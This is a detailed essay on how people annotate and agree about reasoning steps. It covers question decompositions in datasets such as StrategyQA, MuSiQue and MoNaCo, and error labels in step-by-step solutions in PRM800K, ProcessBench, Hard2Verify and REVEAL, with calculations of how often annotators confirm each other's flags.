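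Another check in the paper partly avoids this problem. Several of the paper's authors answered 100 of the questions and explained their reasoning, with the official decomposition hidden unless they asked for it. They used it for only 14 questions, and their explanations matched the official strategy on 86. Even if all 14 were among the matches, their explanations matched on at least 72 of the 86 questions (84%) they answered without it. The authors knew the dataset well, so this figure is probably a bit high. Still, it seems that when a short question depends on one idea, most people find it. I would not extend this to a choice between two transit systems, which has no single idea to find.

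The workers agreed less about evidence. Geva and colleagues measured this by dividing the number of paragraphs that two workers both chose for a step by the number that either chose. The average was 0.43 for paragraphs and 0.69 for whole Wikipedia pages. Much of the disagreement is harmless, since several paragraphs can contain the same fact, and reviewers judged the evidence valid for 93% of sampled steps. But one worker's paragraphs were sufficient for the whole question in only 79 of 100 cases.

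The steps also helped people find evidence. Experts who searched for the official paragraphs found 59% of them with the decomposition and 51% without it, on about 50 questions each. The steps helped the language models of the time only a little. One model answered 70.7% of the questions correctly when given the right paragraphs, and 72.0% when given the steps as well.

Geva and colleagues also trained a model to write decompositions, and it learned the form of a strategy better than when to use it. For "Can a lifeboat rescue people in the Hooke Sea?", it generated steps to find the sea's maximum depth, find how deep a lifeboat can dive, and compare the two. The automatic check on workers' decompositions tests only whether the steps connect properly, so these would have passed.

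### Facts and inferences behind a known answer

R4C and EntailmentBank record why an answer is right. For *R4C*, Inoue, Stenetorp and Inui (2019) gave crowd workers HotpotQA questions and the Wikipedia articles that support the answers. The workers picked an answer and then wrote down the facts it rests on, each as two entities and a relation. For a question about where in New York the director of the film *Big Stone Gap* is based, the first fact links the film to Adriana Trigiani with the relation "is directed by", and the second links Trigiani to Greenwich Village with "is from".

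The article says Trigiani is "based in" Greenwich Village, which doesn't quite mean she is from there, so a strict reviewer would reject the second fact. A more lenient reviewer would see what the worker meant. Two experts checked 50 facts from the dataset against their source sentences, and both accepted 48.

Three people annotated every question in R4C, which makes it unusually informative about how much such annotations vary. Inoue and colleagues scored additional annotations of 100 questions against the existing ones. The average F1 was 69.0 against one reference annotation and 75.6 against the best match among three. Entities matched better than relations (73.4 versus 55.5 with one reference), partly because the score compares spelling, so "is in" and "is located in" count as different.

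These scores are not corrected for chance. A simple program that extracted the main verb and a neighbouring phrase from each key sentence did quite well, scoring 55.4 against three references. Much of the human score therefore probably comes from everybody reading the same highlighted sentences.

Inoue and colleagues also asked three workers whether they could answer each question from the written facts alone. The majority said yes for 95.2% of the annotations, but agreement between workers was low (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.263) because the few who said no seldom did so for the same annotations.

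R4C lists facts without showing how they combine. To record that as well, Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021) trained three students to build trees for grade-school science questions. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* presents the resulting dataset, EntailmentBank. The known facts are the leaves, each intermediate conclusion follows from the statements below it, and the answer is at the root. A tree took about 20 minutes to build, and the whole dataset took about 600 paid hours.

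One question is about a chocolate bar left in the sun, and which of its properties changes as it melts. (Its shape.) The tree starts from facts such as these:

- Matter in the solid phase has a definite shape.
- Matter in the liquid phase has a variable shape.
- Melting means changing from a solid to a liquid.

An annotator can conclude from these premises that solid chocolate has a definite shape and melted chocolate has a variable shape, and therefore that chocolate's shape changes when it melts.

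EntailmentBank's instructions asked annotators to make one inference per step and include all the knowledge a young child would need. Annotators therefore wrote down facts that few adults would state unless asked, such as that a mirror is a kind of reflective object, and so the trees contain 7.6 statements on average. Dalvi and colleagues count 2.4 facts per question in R4C and 2.9 in StrategyQA, though the questions in those datasets are also different.

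A second annotator reviewed the steps of each finished tree and suggested edits. Dalvi and colleagues report no agreement figure, and nobody seems to have independently built a second tree for the same question. But their tests of a model show how much valid trees can vary. When they asked the model to assemble exactly the facts in the official tree, its trees matched the official ones 35.6% of the time, but human judges who read 50 of them considered 58% valid. If those 50 are typical, roughly two in five valid trees differed from the official tree. For the chocolate question, the model's tree was valid but scored zero for its steps because it joined the facts in a different order.

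### Composing questions from the bottom up

In the datasets described so far, people annotate from the top down, starting with a whole question or answer and working out its parts. For *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) worked from the bottom up. They took short questions from five existing datasets, each with its answer and a source paragraph, and used a program to find pairs where the answer to one question appears in the other. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) pairs with "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" The program then linked such pairs into chains and branching graphs of two to four questions.

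Seventeen crowd workers then checked whether the linked names in each graph referred to the same person or thing. They confirmed this 92% of the time, and Trivedi and colleagues discarded the rest. The workers turned each remaining graph into one question, such as "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

Most of the effort went into preventing shortcuts. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and can get the last step right with probability *r* without doing the earlier ones. Working through all *k* steps succeeds with probability at most *p*ᵏ, so skipping the earlier steps is more accurate whenever *r* is greater than *p*ᵏ. With *p* = 0.9 and four steps, *p*ᵏ is about 0.66, so a model with *r* = 0.7 does better by ignoring the first three steps.

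Trivedi and colleagues found a case like this in HotpotQA. The question is about the satirical novel that the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* is best known for, but the supplied text mentions only one person known for a satirical novel, so a reader can answer without identifying the author. To exclude such questions, they set two conditions for a strong model M:

- M(qᵢ with aⱼ hidden, C) ≠ aᵢ, for every question qᵢ that depends on an earlier answer aⱼ
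- M(qᵢ, no text) ≠ aᵢ, for every question qᵢ

Here C is the supplied text and aᵢ is the right answer to qᵢ. The conditions require M to fail if it lacks either the earlier answer or the text. In practice, the filter applied the second condition only to the first question of each pair. Only 26.5% of the second questions met the first condition. A model that could read just one paragraph scored 32.0 F1 on the filtered dataset, against 59.2 on a version built without the filter. The conditions hold only for the models used in the test, and a current model may already know many of the final answers.

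### What bottom-up questions gain and lose

The main benefit is that every step in the decomposition has a known answer and source, which BREAK does not provide. Researchers can see which step a model gets wrong, or make a question unanswerable by removing the source text for one step. The method is also cheap. Trivedi and colleagues spent about $11,000 on crowd workers. StrategyQA cost about the same, at $4 per question, but is a ninth of the size.

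Known steps can also be used to produce training data. When Shin and colleagues applied their training method to MuSiQue, the model answered the sub-questions in order and then the original question, using the last sub-question as a guide. At test time, it had to answer new questions without a decomposition.

The questions are contrived, especially the longer ones. One asks for the number of Germans in a former colony, described only as the one "in Aruba's continent that was governed by Prazeres's country". To answer it, you identify South America, Portugal and Brazil in turn, and then look up the number (5 million). Probably only someone who already had these parts would think to ask the question.

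Wolfson, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *MoNaCo*, tested this impression. They had 18 graduate students judge 900 questions from nine datasets without knowing where each came from. The students rated MuSiQue and the other partly machine-made datasets as much less natural than MoNaCo, whose questions people wrote from scratch. MuSiQue's questions were also less varied. In samples of 200 questions, its decompositions used 30 different sequences of operations, while MoNaCo's used 119. (GPT-4o wrote the MuSiQue decompositions for this comparison, so the counts are only roughly comparable.)

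Annotated chains also leave out alternative routes to the answer. For "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?", MuSiQue's chain goes from Belfast to Northern Ireland to the pound sterling. Most people would probably go straight from Belfast to the pound, or through the United Kingdom. Both routes are sound, but neither would match the official chain. Workers can also change the wording when they write the long question, which is presumably why "mythology" appears in the question about Eutychides but not in its sub-questions.

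Trivedi and colleagues do report agreement among people, but on a different task. Three annotators answered each of 125 questions and marked the paragraphs they needed. Their agreement was 84.1 F1 for answers and 91.4 for paragraphs. This suggests that the questions are clear enough to answer, but nobody asked the annotators to break them into steps. (REVEAL, a later dataset of step labels, reuses questions from both MuSiQue and StrategyQA.)

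### Plans that expand into hundreds of questions

MoNaCo, whose team included the researchers who led BREAK, StrategyQA and MuSiQue, returns to top-down decomposition for much longer questions. Workers wrote questions that a particular kind of person might ask, such as a history professor or an amateur chef. One question is whether left-wing parties in European countries are more likely than right-wing ones to have a woman as leader. Its decomposition has 16 steps, and the evidence comes from 719 Wikipedia pages.

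Four crowd workers who already knew BREAK's notation wrote the decompositions. A program then expanded each decomposition into sub-questions. For example, once workers had listed the parties, a step about the leader's gender became a separate question for each party. Ten workers answered the sub-questions, about 90,000 in all, and the program did the counting, averaging and comparing. Decompositions average five steps and expand into an average of 66.5 sub-questions, with a median of 23.

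Writing a plan cost 50 cents, while answering the sub-questions cost about $19 per question, or $25,000 in total, at the stated rates. If costs are divided similarly in oversight by decomposition, most of the human effort will go into carrying out or checking the steps, and very little into choosing them.

Wolfson and colleagues acknowledge that a question can have several valid decompositions at different granularities, depending on the information source. They limited the choice by requiring each sub-question to be answerable from a single Wikipedia page. They also reviewed every decomposition and corrected 14%, mainly because of notation errors or sub-questions that could not be answered from Wikipedia.

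For sub-questions with one answer, they compared the worker's answer with one that GPT-4o had given separately, and brought in another worker if the two differed. For lists, two workers answered each question, and their lists A and B had to overlap enough:

overlap = |A ∩ B| / max(|A|, |B|)

Two lists matched if their overlap exceeded 0.77 and their lengths differed by less than a quarter of the longer list's length. If the first two lists didn't match, the question went to more workers until two did. The paper doesn't report how often the first two matched.

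The rule can also remove correct answers. If one worker finds ten parties and another finds eight of the same ten, the overlap is 0.8 and the lists pass. Only the eight shared parties enter the official list, so no later sub-question covers the other two.

### More freedom, less consistency?

None of these papers gave annotators the same questions with different amounts of freedom, so comparing the papers also means comparing different tasks and measures. Even so, annotators in StrategyQA and R4C agreed more on the outline of the reasoning than on its details. They tended to choose the same strategy and name the same entities, but differed over which paragraph to cite or how to phrase a relation. EntailmentBank's restructured trees also fit this pattern, since the facts stayed the same while the intermediate steps changed.

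Giving annotators less freedom makes the data more uniform, but often because the researchers have already made the choices on which annotators might have differed. StrategyQA's workers received the facts, R4C's received highlighted sentences, and MuSiQue's received the entire decomposition. This is a sensible way to build a test with one official answer per step, but the resulting uniformity is weak evidence that people would arrive at those steps independently. A verifier that accepts only the official steps will reject good reasoning, as the scoring of the chocolate tree did.

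### Model scores on MoNaCo

Wolfson and colleagues had 15 models answer the questions from memory. OpenAI's o3 did best, with an F1 of 61.2 and fully correct answers to 38.7% of the questions. GPT-5 scored 60.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 59.1. The *MoNaCo Leaderboard* ranks these three in the same order, and the University of Pennsylvania's post *MoNaCo* (July 2026) still lists o3's result as the highest. All three models date from 2025 and are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to what AI can do now.

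Searching does not automatically help. *Pix2Evidence* (2026) let GPT-5 make up to 15 searches per question, with three results each. Across six versions of the search tool, GPT-5 scored between 46.7 and 48.2 on a similar F1 measure, below its original score from memory. The set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison, but at most 45 results is not many for a question that may need hundreds of pages.

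Wolfson and colleagues put 21 worked examples in the prompt, with all their steps and intermediate answers. This raised the scores of seven models without built-in reasoning by about 1 to 6 points, and GPT-4o went from 49.0 to 55.1. Examples with only a short explanation did not help, so the models benefited from seeing how to write out intermediate answers. The study did not test whether a model does better when given the human steps as a plan for the question it is answering.

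Supplying the evidence helped more. With all the official documents in its prompt, GPT-4o reached 58.7, so missing information accounted for nearly ten points of its shortfall. The remaining errors must come largely from reading and combining the documents. A human plan might well help with that, particularly if a program did the arithmetic.

Even a good plan can lead to a wrong answer if its steps are answered incorrectly. When GPT-4o was asked to produce the lists that MoNaCo's plans rely on, it found 61% of the items on lists of two to five items, 28% on lists of 101 to 500, and 2.5% on longer ones. Most of the items it named were correct, so a reviewer who checked only those could approve most of them without noticing that most of a long list was missing.

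## Marking errors in step-by-step mathematics

Labeling the steps of a solution leaves much less to decide than writing a decomposition, and in mathematics there is usually an objective answer to where a solution goes wrong. Annotators still agree less as the problems get harder, and there is also less evidence of how well they agree. Of the four main annotation efforts, only the one on grade-school problems reports agreement corrected for chance.

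### How often a second rater confirms a flaw

Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first "major mistake", if there was one, in a solution to a GSM8K problem. A major mistake is a step that gives false information, or one that is true but would have to be undone to reach a correct solution.

Annotators checked three solutions to each problem. After cleaning, the training data contained 1,560 solutions to 530 problems, with 9,856 step labels. Agreement on this task was 92%, with a kappa of 0.915.

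They also wanted to know how often models reach right answers by faulty reasoning. For this, two raters checked about 200 right-answer solutions from each of ten models, and here agreement was 87% with a kappa of 0.34. From these two numbers we can work out roughly how often one rater confirmed the other's flag. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the agreement expected by chance:

p_e = (p_o − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.87 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) ≈ 0.803

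Suppose both raters flag the same share of solutions, *f*. By chance, they would both flag a solution with probability *f*² and both pass it with probability (1 − *f*)². So:

*f*² + (1 − *f*)² ≈ 0.803, which gives *f* ≈ 0.11

Out of 100 solutions, then, each rater flagged about 11. They disagreed about 13, so each flagged about 6.5 that the other passed. That leaves about 4.6 that both flagged, or 41% of each rater's total. In other words, a second rater confirmed only about four in ten flagged solutions. (If one rater was stricter, the other confirmed fewer than that of the strict rater's flags, and the strict rater confirmed more of the lenient one's.)

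The error rates that Uesato and colleagues published for each model allow a rough check. Averaged over the ten models, each rater flagged 8.0% of solutions and both flagged 2.4%, so the confirmation rate is closer to 30%. It was about 40% for the three models that chose their answers by majority vote, which had some of the highest flaw rates, but only about 11% for the five models with the fewest flaws. In roughly 1,000 solutions from those five, each rater flagged about 38 and both flagged about 4.

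Some of this is to be expected. If raters wrongly flag a few steps whatever they read, false flags make up a larger share of the total as real errors become rarer. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. Either way, one rater's objection to a step is probably weaker evidence of an error when the model is better, unless the raters improve too.

Uesato and colleagues printed five flagged solutions, picked at random from one model, and two of the flags are doubtful. One is on the blank line that an annotator took for an error. The other is on a step that correctly puts the cost of sixty ten-cent cookies at $6, presumably flagged because the calculation inside it reads .1000000000000002 where it should read .10. Most raters would surely flag a third solution, in which Sam sells 65 crates of bread against a target of 120. The model wrongly adds up the sales as 55, gets 65 crates left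 over, takes that for the number sold, and subtracts again to reach the right answer, 55.

They gave up on having annotators correct the faulty step partly because people would write the result of a calculation before the calculation itself. That is natural for someone who already knows the result, but hard to imitate for a model that writes from left to right. Early in their project, OpenAI's team let labellers write their own step if every step the model proposed was bad, but they dropped this too because the solutions tended to get stuck. Annotators in both projects ended up only judging steps.

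### What "neutral" means in PRM800K

OpenAI's PRM800K dataset is about eighty times the size of DeepMind's. Its problems come from MATH, a collection of competition problems for high-school students. Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. For training, they excluded labels gathered for quality control and labels on steps where the labeller could not complete the task, but they did not exclude any because two labellers disagreed. This left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

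About 5% of the labels come from an early phase in which labellers judged several possible continuations at every step. Many were nearly identical, and labellers spent a lot of time on long, uninteresting solutions. In the main phase, they judged one complete solution at a time and stopped at the first step they rated negative. The researchers mostly picked solutions that their latest verifier rated highly despite a wrong final answer, since the verifier had to be mistaken about at least one step in each.

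This choice probably also made labelling easier. Only 14% of the solutions in the dataset reach the right answer, and labellers knew what it was. They could therefore usually tell that a solution contained a mistake and only had to find it, as in the DeepMind task with 92% agreement. PRM800K has relatively few solutions with right answers, which DeepMind's raters found hard to agree about.

The paper has two different definitions of a neutral step. The main text describes neutral as a label for ambiguity, for example when a step is subtly misleading or is a poor suggestion that is still technically valid. The appendix, which summarises the labelling instructions, has the version given earlier, in which a neutral step is correct but makes no progress. It adds that the step must be appropriate in context and easy to verify, and a step that fails either condition is negative. The definitions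 lead to different labels for the same step:

| Step | Main text | Appendix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restates a fact from the problem | positive | neutral |
| Is valid but a poor idea | neutral | probably negative |
| Is subtly misleading | neutral | negative |
| Is correct but hides a long calculation | probably positive | negative |

The labellers presumably worked from something close to the appendix. If so, some steps labelled negative contain no mathematical error. Later users have mostly read "neutral" in the appendix's sense too. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) treats a neutral step as free of errors but not optimal, and Lightman and colleagues got their best results when they counted neutral steps as positive. Counting them as positive is harmless if the labellers did what the appendix describes. But if some of them followed the idea in the main text, the steps counted as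 positive include subtly misleading ones that an overseer would very much want to catch.

The 75% sometimes quoted as PRM800K's agreement rate is the pass mark of the entrance test, which compared labellers with the researchers. The researchers had marked which steps in the test questions could reasonably be called incorrect, so a question could have more than one acceptable answer. Two labellers who barely passed could agree with each other on anything from half of the questions to all of them, depending on whether they made the same mistakes.

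Lightman and colleagues kept testing labellers after the entrance test. They included 10 to 20 known problems in each of the ten rounds of data collection, removed labellers whose work declined too much, and wrote teaching material about common mistakes. This should have made the labels more accurate and uniform, but they give no figure for agreement between labellers. The unfiltered release still contains the quality-control labels, so somebody could probably calculate agreement on those items, though the labellers had extra coaching on the kind of mistake that came up in them.

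### Discarding what experts cannot agree on

In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recruited people with doctoral-level training in mathematics to find the earliest error in 3,400 solutions by twelve open models. The problems come from GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The last two contain olympiad-level problems, which are difficult even for people with this training.

One MATH problem is to find the whole number *n* between 0 and 180 for which cos *n*° equals cos 568°. The model correctly subtracts 360 to get 208. It then equates the cosine of an angle with the cosine of 180° minus that angle, when the sign should flip, and ends up with 28 instead of 152. The label marks the step with the false identity. Later steps are unlabeled because people can reasonably disagree about whether a valid deduction from a false premise is correct.

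Zheng and colleagues changed how solutions were divided into steps before anyone labelled them. Models usually separate steps with blank lines, but some inserted one after almost every sentence and others wrote long paragraphs containing several deductions. The researchers removed all the line breaks and had another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, insert new ones so that each step was a complete piece of reasoning. The model changed the wording in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and the researchers discarded any solution whose final answer had changed. This made the steps more uniform, but it also meant that a model decided what counted as one step. That affects agreement between annotators, who can much more easily pick the same paragraph as the location of an error than the same line.

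At first, the experts worked without reference solutions. They hesitated whenever they were unsure how to solve a problem, which made them slower and less accurate, so the researchers gave them reference solutions but told them to still check every step. Withholding the solutions, as OpenAI did, may not be realistic for problems at this level, but some of the agreement between experts may now come from reading the same solution.

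Three experts labelled each solution. If they did not all give the same answer, a fourth and then a fifth joined, until three agreed. If no three of the five agreed, the researchers discarded the solution. This happened often, and they discarded about 30% of solutions overall. Among the solutions they kept, the first three experts were unanimous in the following shares:

| Source of the problem | Solutions with an error | Solutions without an error |
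| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% |

These figures overstate agreement among the annotators because they exclude the solutions on which no three experts could agree. The first three experts were unanimous on about 66% of the 3,400 solutions that were kept. Almost none of the discarded solutions can have had a unanimous first three, so the share across everything the experts labelled was only about 46%.

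Agreement on GSM8K errors is surprisingly low. The table implies that two of ProcessBench's first three experts picked the same step between 74% and 78% of the time, while DeepMind's annotators agreed 92% of the time on problems from the same collection. ProcessBench's annotators were probably the better mathematicians, but DeepMind had removed its four least consistent annotators before calculating the figure, and asked only for *major* mistakes. The two sets of solutions also came from different models. On Omni-MATH errors, two of ProcessBench's first three experts agreed between 56% and 65% of the time.

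Without any filtering, agreement on the exact step may be lower still. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), pairs of physicists looking for the first error in solutions to physics problems agreed 86% of the time on whether there was an error, 43% on which step it was in, and 64% if a difference of one step counted as a match. The sample seems to have been only 18 solutions, so the numbers are rough, but agreement was much lower on where the error was than on whether there was one.

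For *MathDebugger*, Liang, Qiang and colleagues (2025) had two annotators independently judge whether each of 2,000 answers was correct, without asking them to locate the errors. Fleiss' kappa was 0.87 on problems derived from GSM8K and 0.76 on those derived from MATH. If annotators flagged about as many answers as turned out to be wrong, the same calculation as before implies that a second annotator confirmed around 90% of flags on the easier GSM8K problems and 85% on the harder MATH problems, far more than the four in ten for DeepMind's raters. The likely reason is that DeepMind's raters saw only solutions with right answers, while nearly a third of the answers in MathDebugger are wrong, most of them through errors of logic or calculation. MathDebugger also leaves out answers with more than one type of error, which are probably harder to judge.

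In ProcessBench, experts agreed much more often about solutions without an error. Part of this is built into the task. Two people who notice nothing give the same label automatically, while two who notice something must also choose the same step. The consensus rule can therefore hide errors that most experts miss. Imagine a flaw that each expert has a 30% chance of spotting. At least three of five experts will miss it about 84% of the time, and the solution will go into the benchmark as correct. (If each has a 70% chance and they all point to the same step, the rule gets it right 84% of the time, so it helps with errors that most experts can see.)

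Zheng and colleagues had one safeguard against missed errors. They discarded any solution that had a wrong final answer but in which the experts found no error. This happened in fewer than 1% of cases, mostly at olympiad level, which is reassuring. But the check can't catch missed errors when the final answer is right, and experts also have less reason to suspect a mistake in those cases.

Discarding contested solutions makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it means that a model can do well on ProcessBench by finding errors that at least three experts agreed on. The benchmark does not directly measure performance on the solutions that experts disagreed about, where an overseer would most want help. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the discarded solutions may belong to especially hard problems, some of which were probably beyond the annotators.

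The discards also make ProcessBench's best-known finding less precise. Among solutions with correct final answers, the share with an error in their steps was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. If the researchers also discarded 30% of the correct-answer solutions on Omni-MATH, the true share there could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the discarded solutions had an error, to 66%, if all of them did. The upper half of that range seems more likely to me, since experts disagreed more about flawed solutions.

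*LSR-Ben* (2026), which applies a similar procedure to logic and science problems, discarded only about 15% of its solutions. This lower rate does not necessarily mean that its annotators agreed more, because they could skip anything they felt unqualified to judge.

### Steps that depend on an earlier error

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) covers harder material, proofs that leading models of 2025 wrote for recent olympiad problems. It contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 problems from ten competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad. Annotators labelled all 1,860 steps and found 780 incorrect.

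Hard2Verify's annotators kept marking steps after the first error, unlike ProcessBench's. Under Hard2Verify's guidelines, a step that relies on an earlier mistake is wrong even if it follows correctly from that mistake, whereas many exams would give credit for it. For example, if one step claims that 1 + 1 = 3 and the next adds 5 to get 8, both are wrong, even though 3 + 5 is 8. A later step that does not depend on the error can still be correct.

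The four datasets would therefore contain different labels for the same solution. Suppose a model works out the cost of a museum trip and gets the children's tickets wrong:

| Step | DeepMind | PRM800K | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Three adults at $12 pay $36 | correct | positive | – | correct |
| 2. Four children at $5 pay $25 | incorrect | negative | **first error** | incorrect |
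| 3. The tickets cost $61 | incorrect | – | – | incorrect |
| 4. Two hours' parking at $4 costs $8 | incorrect | – | – | correct |
| 5. The trip costs $69 | incorrect | – | – | incorrect |

Step 4 is correct by itself, but it counts as incorrect under DeepMind's rule because it comes after the error. Anyone who combines these datasets or compares their error rates has to convert the labels first. The safest label to convert to is the first error, which all four datasets record in some form.

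Hard2Verify's rule also means that most of its incorrect steps are not first errors. The verifiers' published scores imply that 42 of the 200 solutions were correct throughout. The other 158 each have one first error, so about 620 of the 780 incorrect steps are later ones that either rest on an earlier mistake or contain a new one. This would make any step-by-step agreement figure hard to interpret, because two annotators who disagreed only about one early step could label ten later steps differently.

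Some errors have no obvious location. If a proof forgets a case, the mistake is in what the model left out, and annotators could reasonably blame the step that set up the cases, the step where the missing case should have come, or the conclusion. Hard2Verify's guidelines settle this by telling them to mark the conclusion. If the gap is in an intermediate result, they mark the step that states the result and everything that depends on it. The example in the guidelines is a proof about all real numbers that treats positive and negative numbers separately, but covers only whole numbers in the positive case. (It also leaves out zero, which by the same guidelines makes the last step wrong as well.)

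Conventions like this one can raise agreement considerably without anyone getting better at finding errors. Other teams also choose different conventions. Hard2Verify's annotators had to record every error, however small. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), experts record the first fatal error, after which the proof as a whole no longer works, separately from recoverable errors, which are local defects that do not necessarily invalidate the proof. Hard2Verify treats a proof with one harmless slip as incorrect. AdvancedMathBench would not count it as fully correct either, but its labels would show that the argument still works, which matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to rely on the proof.

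Pandit and colleagues say their labels passed three rounds of independent agreement checks. According to the appendix, one person labelled each solution, and three rounds of review followed to settle disagreements. Of the 52 annotators, 35 had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. The annotators had the official solutions and could use the internet, Python, Mathematica and language models. Pandit and colleagues do not report kappa, percentage agreement or how many labels the reviewers changed.

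Grading a solution took 90 minutes on average and up to four hours. Reviewing took 63 minutes. For 200 solutions, that comes to 300 hours of grading and 210 of review, which fits the reported total of "over 500 hours" if the 63 minutes covers all three rounds. Each review would then have taken about 21 minutes, enough for a careful reader to catch a lot but hardly enough to redo 90 minutes of work, so the reviewers were probably checking existing labels. The use of language models could also lead to shared errors, because two annotators who consult the same model may adopt the same mistake.

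These hours also indicate roughly how much labor oversight at this level would require. Each label took about 16 minutes of skilled work, and someone first had to supply an official solution.

### Errors that the annotators missed

By 2026, verifiers had become good enough to find mistakes in the labels. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, had language models check a proof several times and rejected it if any check found an error. In their best version, the model checked the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter. Taking a majority vote among the checks hardly helped, because the vote misses any error that most of the checks overlook.

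They tested this on Hard2Verify and on IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 olympiad-level proofs graded by human experts. They then read some IMO-GradingBench cases in which the model had rejected a proof with full marks, and judged whether the model's objection was sound.

| Model that rejected the proof | Cases read | Critical error | Minor error | Baseless objection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
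| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

A critical error here is either an error that affects the correctness of the whole proof or a gap that would be difficult to fill. GPT-5-mini rejected 15% of the proofs with full marks. If the 20 cases are typical, about 7% or 8% of the proofs with full marks contain a critical error that the human graders missed, counting only errors that GPT-5-mini noticed. Huang and colleagues conclude that both benchmarks are no longer reliable for the strongest models, though all the counts they give are for IMO-GradingBench. They also read the proofs themselves, and their method looks better if the labels are wrong. But they published the cases, so readers can check the reported errors, which is much easier than finding them.

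That is encouraging for oversight because it suggests that people can use a model's objections to correct labels they could not have got right alone. But the model has to be good. Someone following up Qwen3-30B-A3B's objections would have spent nine-tenths of the effort on errors that did not exist.

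## Marking steps in factual, scientific and agent tasks

Outside mathematics, published agreement between annotators on step labels ranges from mediocre to almost perfect. Most of this variation seems to come from what researchers asked annotators to decide and how much help they gave them, so the high figures are weak evidence that people can judge open-ended reasoning reliably. The most informative dataset is one with low agreement, because its creators kept every annotator's label and written reasons and investigated why they disagreed.

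### Facts and logic as separate tasks

Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, introduced REVEAL, a dataset of labelled steps from models' answers to general-knowledge questions. Golovneva and colleagues had already collected similar judgements for *ROSCOE* (2023), a suite of automatic measures that score reasoning for qualities such as factual support and logic. According to Jacovi and colleagues, that work showed that agreement between annotators was hard to reach and the labels were expensive.

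The questions came from StrategyQA, the two-step part of MuSiQue, a set of plausible and implausible sentences about sport, and estimation problems such as how much water a school uses in a week. Three language models of the time answered them. Each sentence in an answer counted as one step, which gave 4,207 steps in 1,226 answers.

In the logic task, annotators decided whether a step was relevant, whether it introduced facts or drew an inference, and whether any inference followed from the earlier steps. They had to assume all the stated facts were true. For example, if the stated populations are 39.53 million for Texas and 39.24 million for California, the inference that Texas has more people counts as correct, even though the figure for Texas is wrong.

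In the factual task, annotators compared each factual step with up to three Wikipedia paragraphs and marked it as fully supported, partially supported, contradicted or unsupported. Jacovi and colleagues separated this task from checking inferences because the two require different kinds of attention. Checking a claim against a paragraph takes close reading of a few sentences, while checking an inference takes the whole answer and some background knowledge, and people do both less well when they try to do them at once.

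Five people from a pool of 13 labelled each item in each task and justified their choices in writing. The researchers themselves filled gaps in about 5% of the labels, with three judgements instead of five. Labelling one step took five to ten minutes, so five labels for a single sentence took 25 to 50 minutes of work.

Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 for factual support and 0.46 for logic. In the logic task, the final labels were "correct" for 87.5% of inferences. If individual annotators also rejected about 12.5%, two of them gave the same verdict roughly 88% of the time, but a second annotator confirmed only about half of the first one's rejections. That is slightly better than the four in ten for DeepMind's raters, who were also looking for rare errors, in their case in mathematics.

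Jacovi and colleagues set aside any answer with a step where fewer than three of the five annotators agreed on a label. This removed 18% of the answers, although only about 6% of the steps lacked a majority label. They released these answers separately, with all five sets of labels, as examples of borderline cases.

The rule was much stricter for facts than for logic. A three-to-two split on an inference counted as decided, so five people choosing between "correct" and "incorrect" would always reach a decision. The 52 logical steps were presumably left undecided because some annotators gave no verdict, thinking the step was irrelevant or contained no inference.

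A step labelled "unsupported" is not necessarily false. Jacovi and colleagues checked 40 unsupported steps and found that 21 were true. One of these gave the size of a king-size bed, correctly, as 76 inches wide and 80 inches long, but the search had returned irrelevant paragraphs. If those 40 are typical, about a fifth of the factual steps in the main dataset are true statements labelled unsupported.

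### Why five people split

For each of the 251 undecided steps, Jacovi and colleagues read the labels and the written reasons and assigned one or more of 13 causes. The ten commonest were:

| Cause | Factual steps | Logical steps | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 25.6% | 15.4% | The paragraph says an animal has prey, and the step calls it a predator |
| Boundary between labels | 23.6% | – | The claim could be partially supported or unsupported |
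| Specialised knowledge | 13.1% | 7.7% | The step depends on the rules of a sport |
| Missing "about" | 13.1% | – | The step gives a rounded figure as if it were exact |
| Unclear reference | 12.6% | 30.8% | "Westworld" could be the film or the television series |
| Averages and ranges | 10.1% | – | The step picks one number from a range in the paragraph |
| Time | 9.5% | 1.9% | The step says Maradona "is" a footballer, and the paragraph says "former" |
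| Calculation or units | – | 42.3% | The step converts units in a way that is hard to check |
| Earlier invalid inference | 0.5% | 28.8% | The step builds on a conclusion that does not follow |
| Relevance | – | 23.1% | The step may or may not help to answer the question |

Very few of the disagreements in factual tasks are about the facts themselves. All five annotators presumably knew that a civil war takes place within one country, but they differed over whether they could use that knowledge when the instructions told them to go strictly by the paragraph. Similarly, annotators don't need to know more about Maradona to decide whether "is a footballer" is acceptable for a retired one. Jacovi and colleagues think clearer instructions about general knowledge and the boundaries between labels would reduce such disagreements. This is probably right, but, as with the conventions for marking proofs,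 clearer instructions wouldn't make annotators better at spotting errors.

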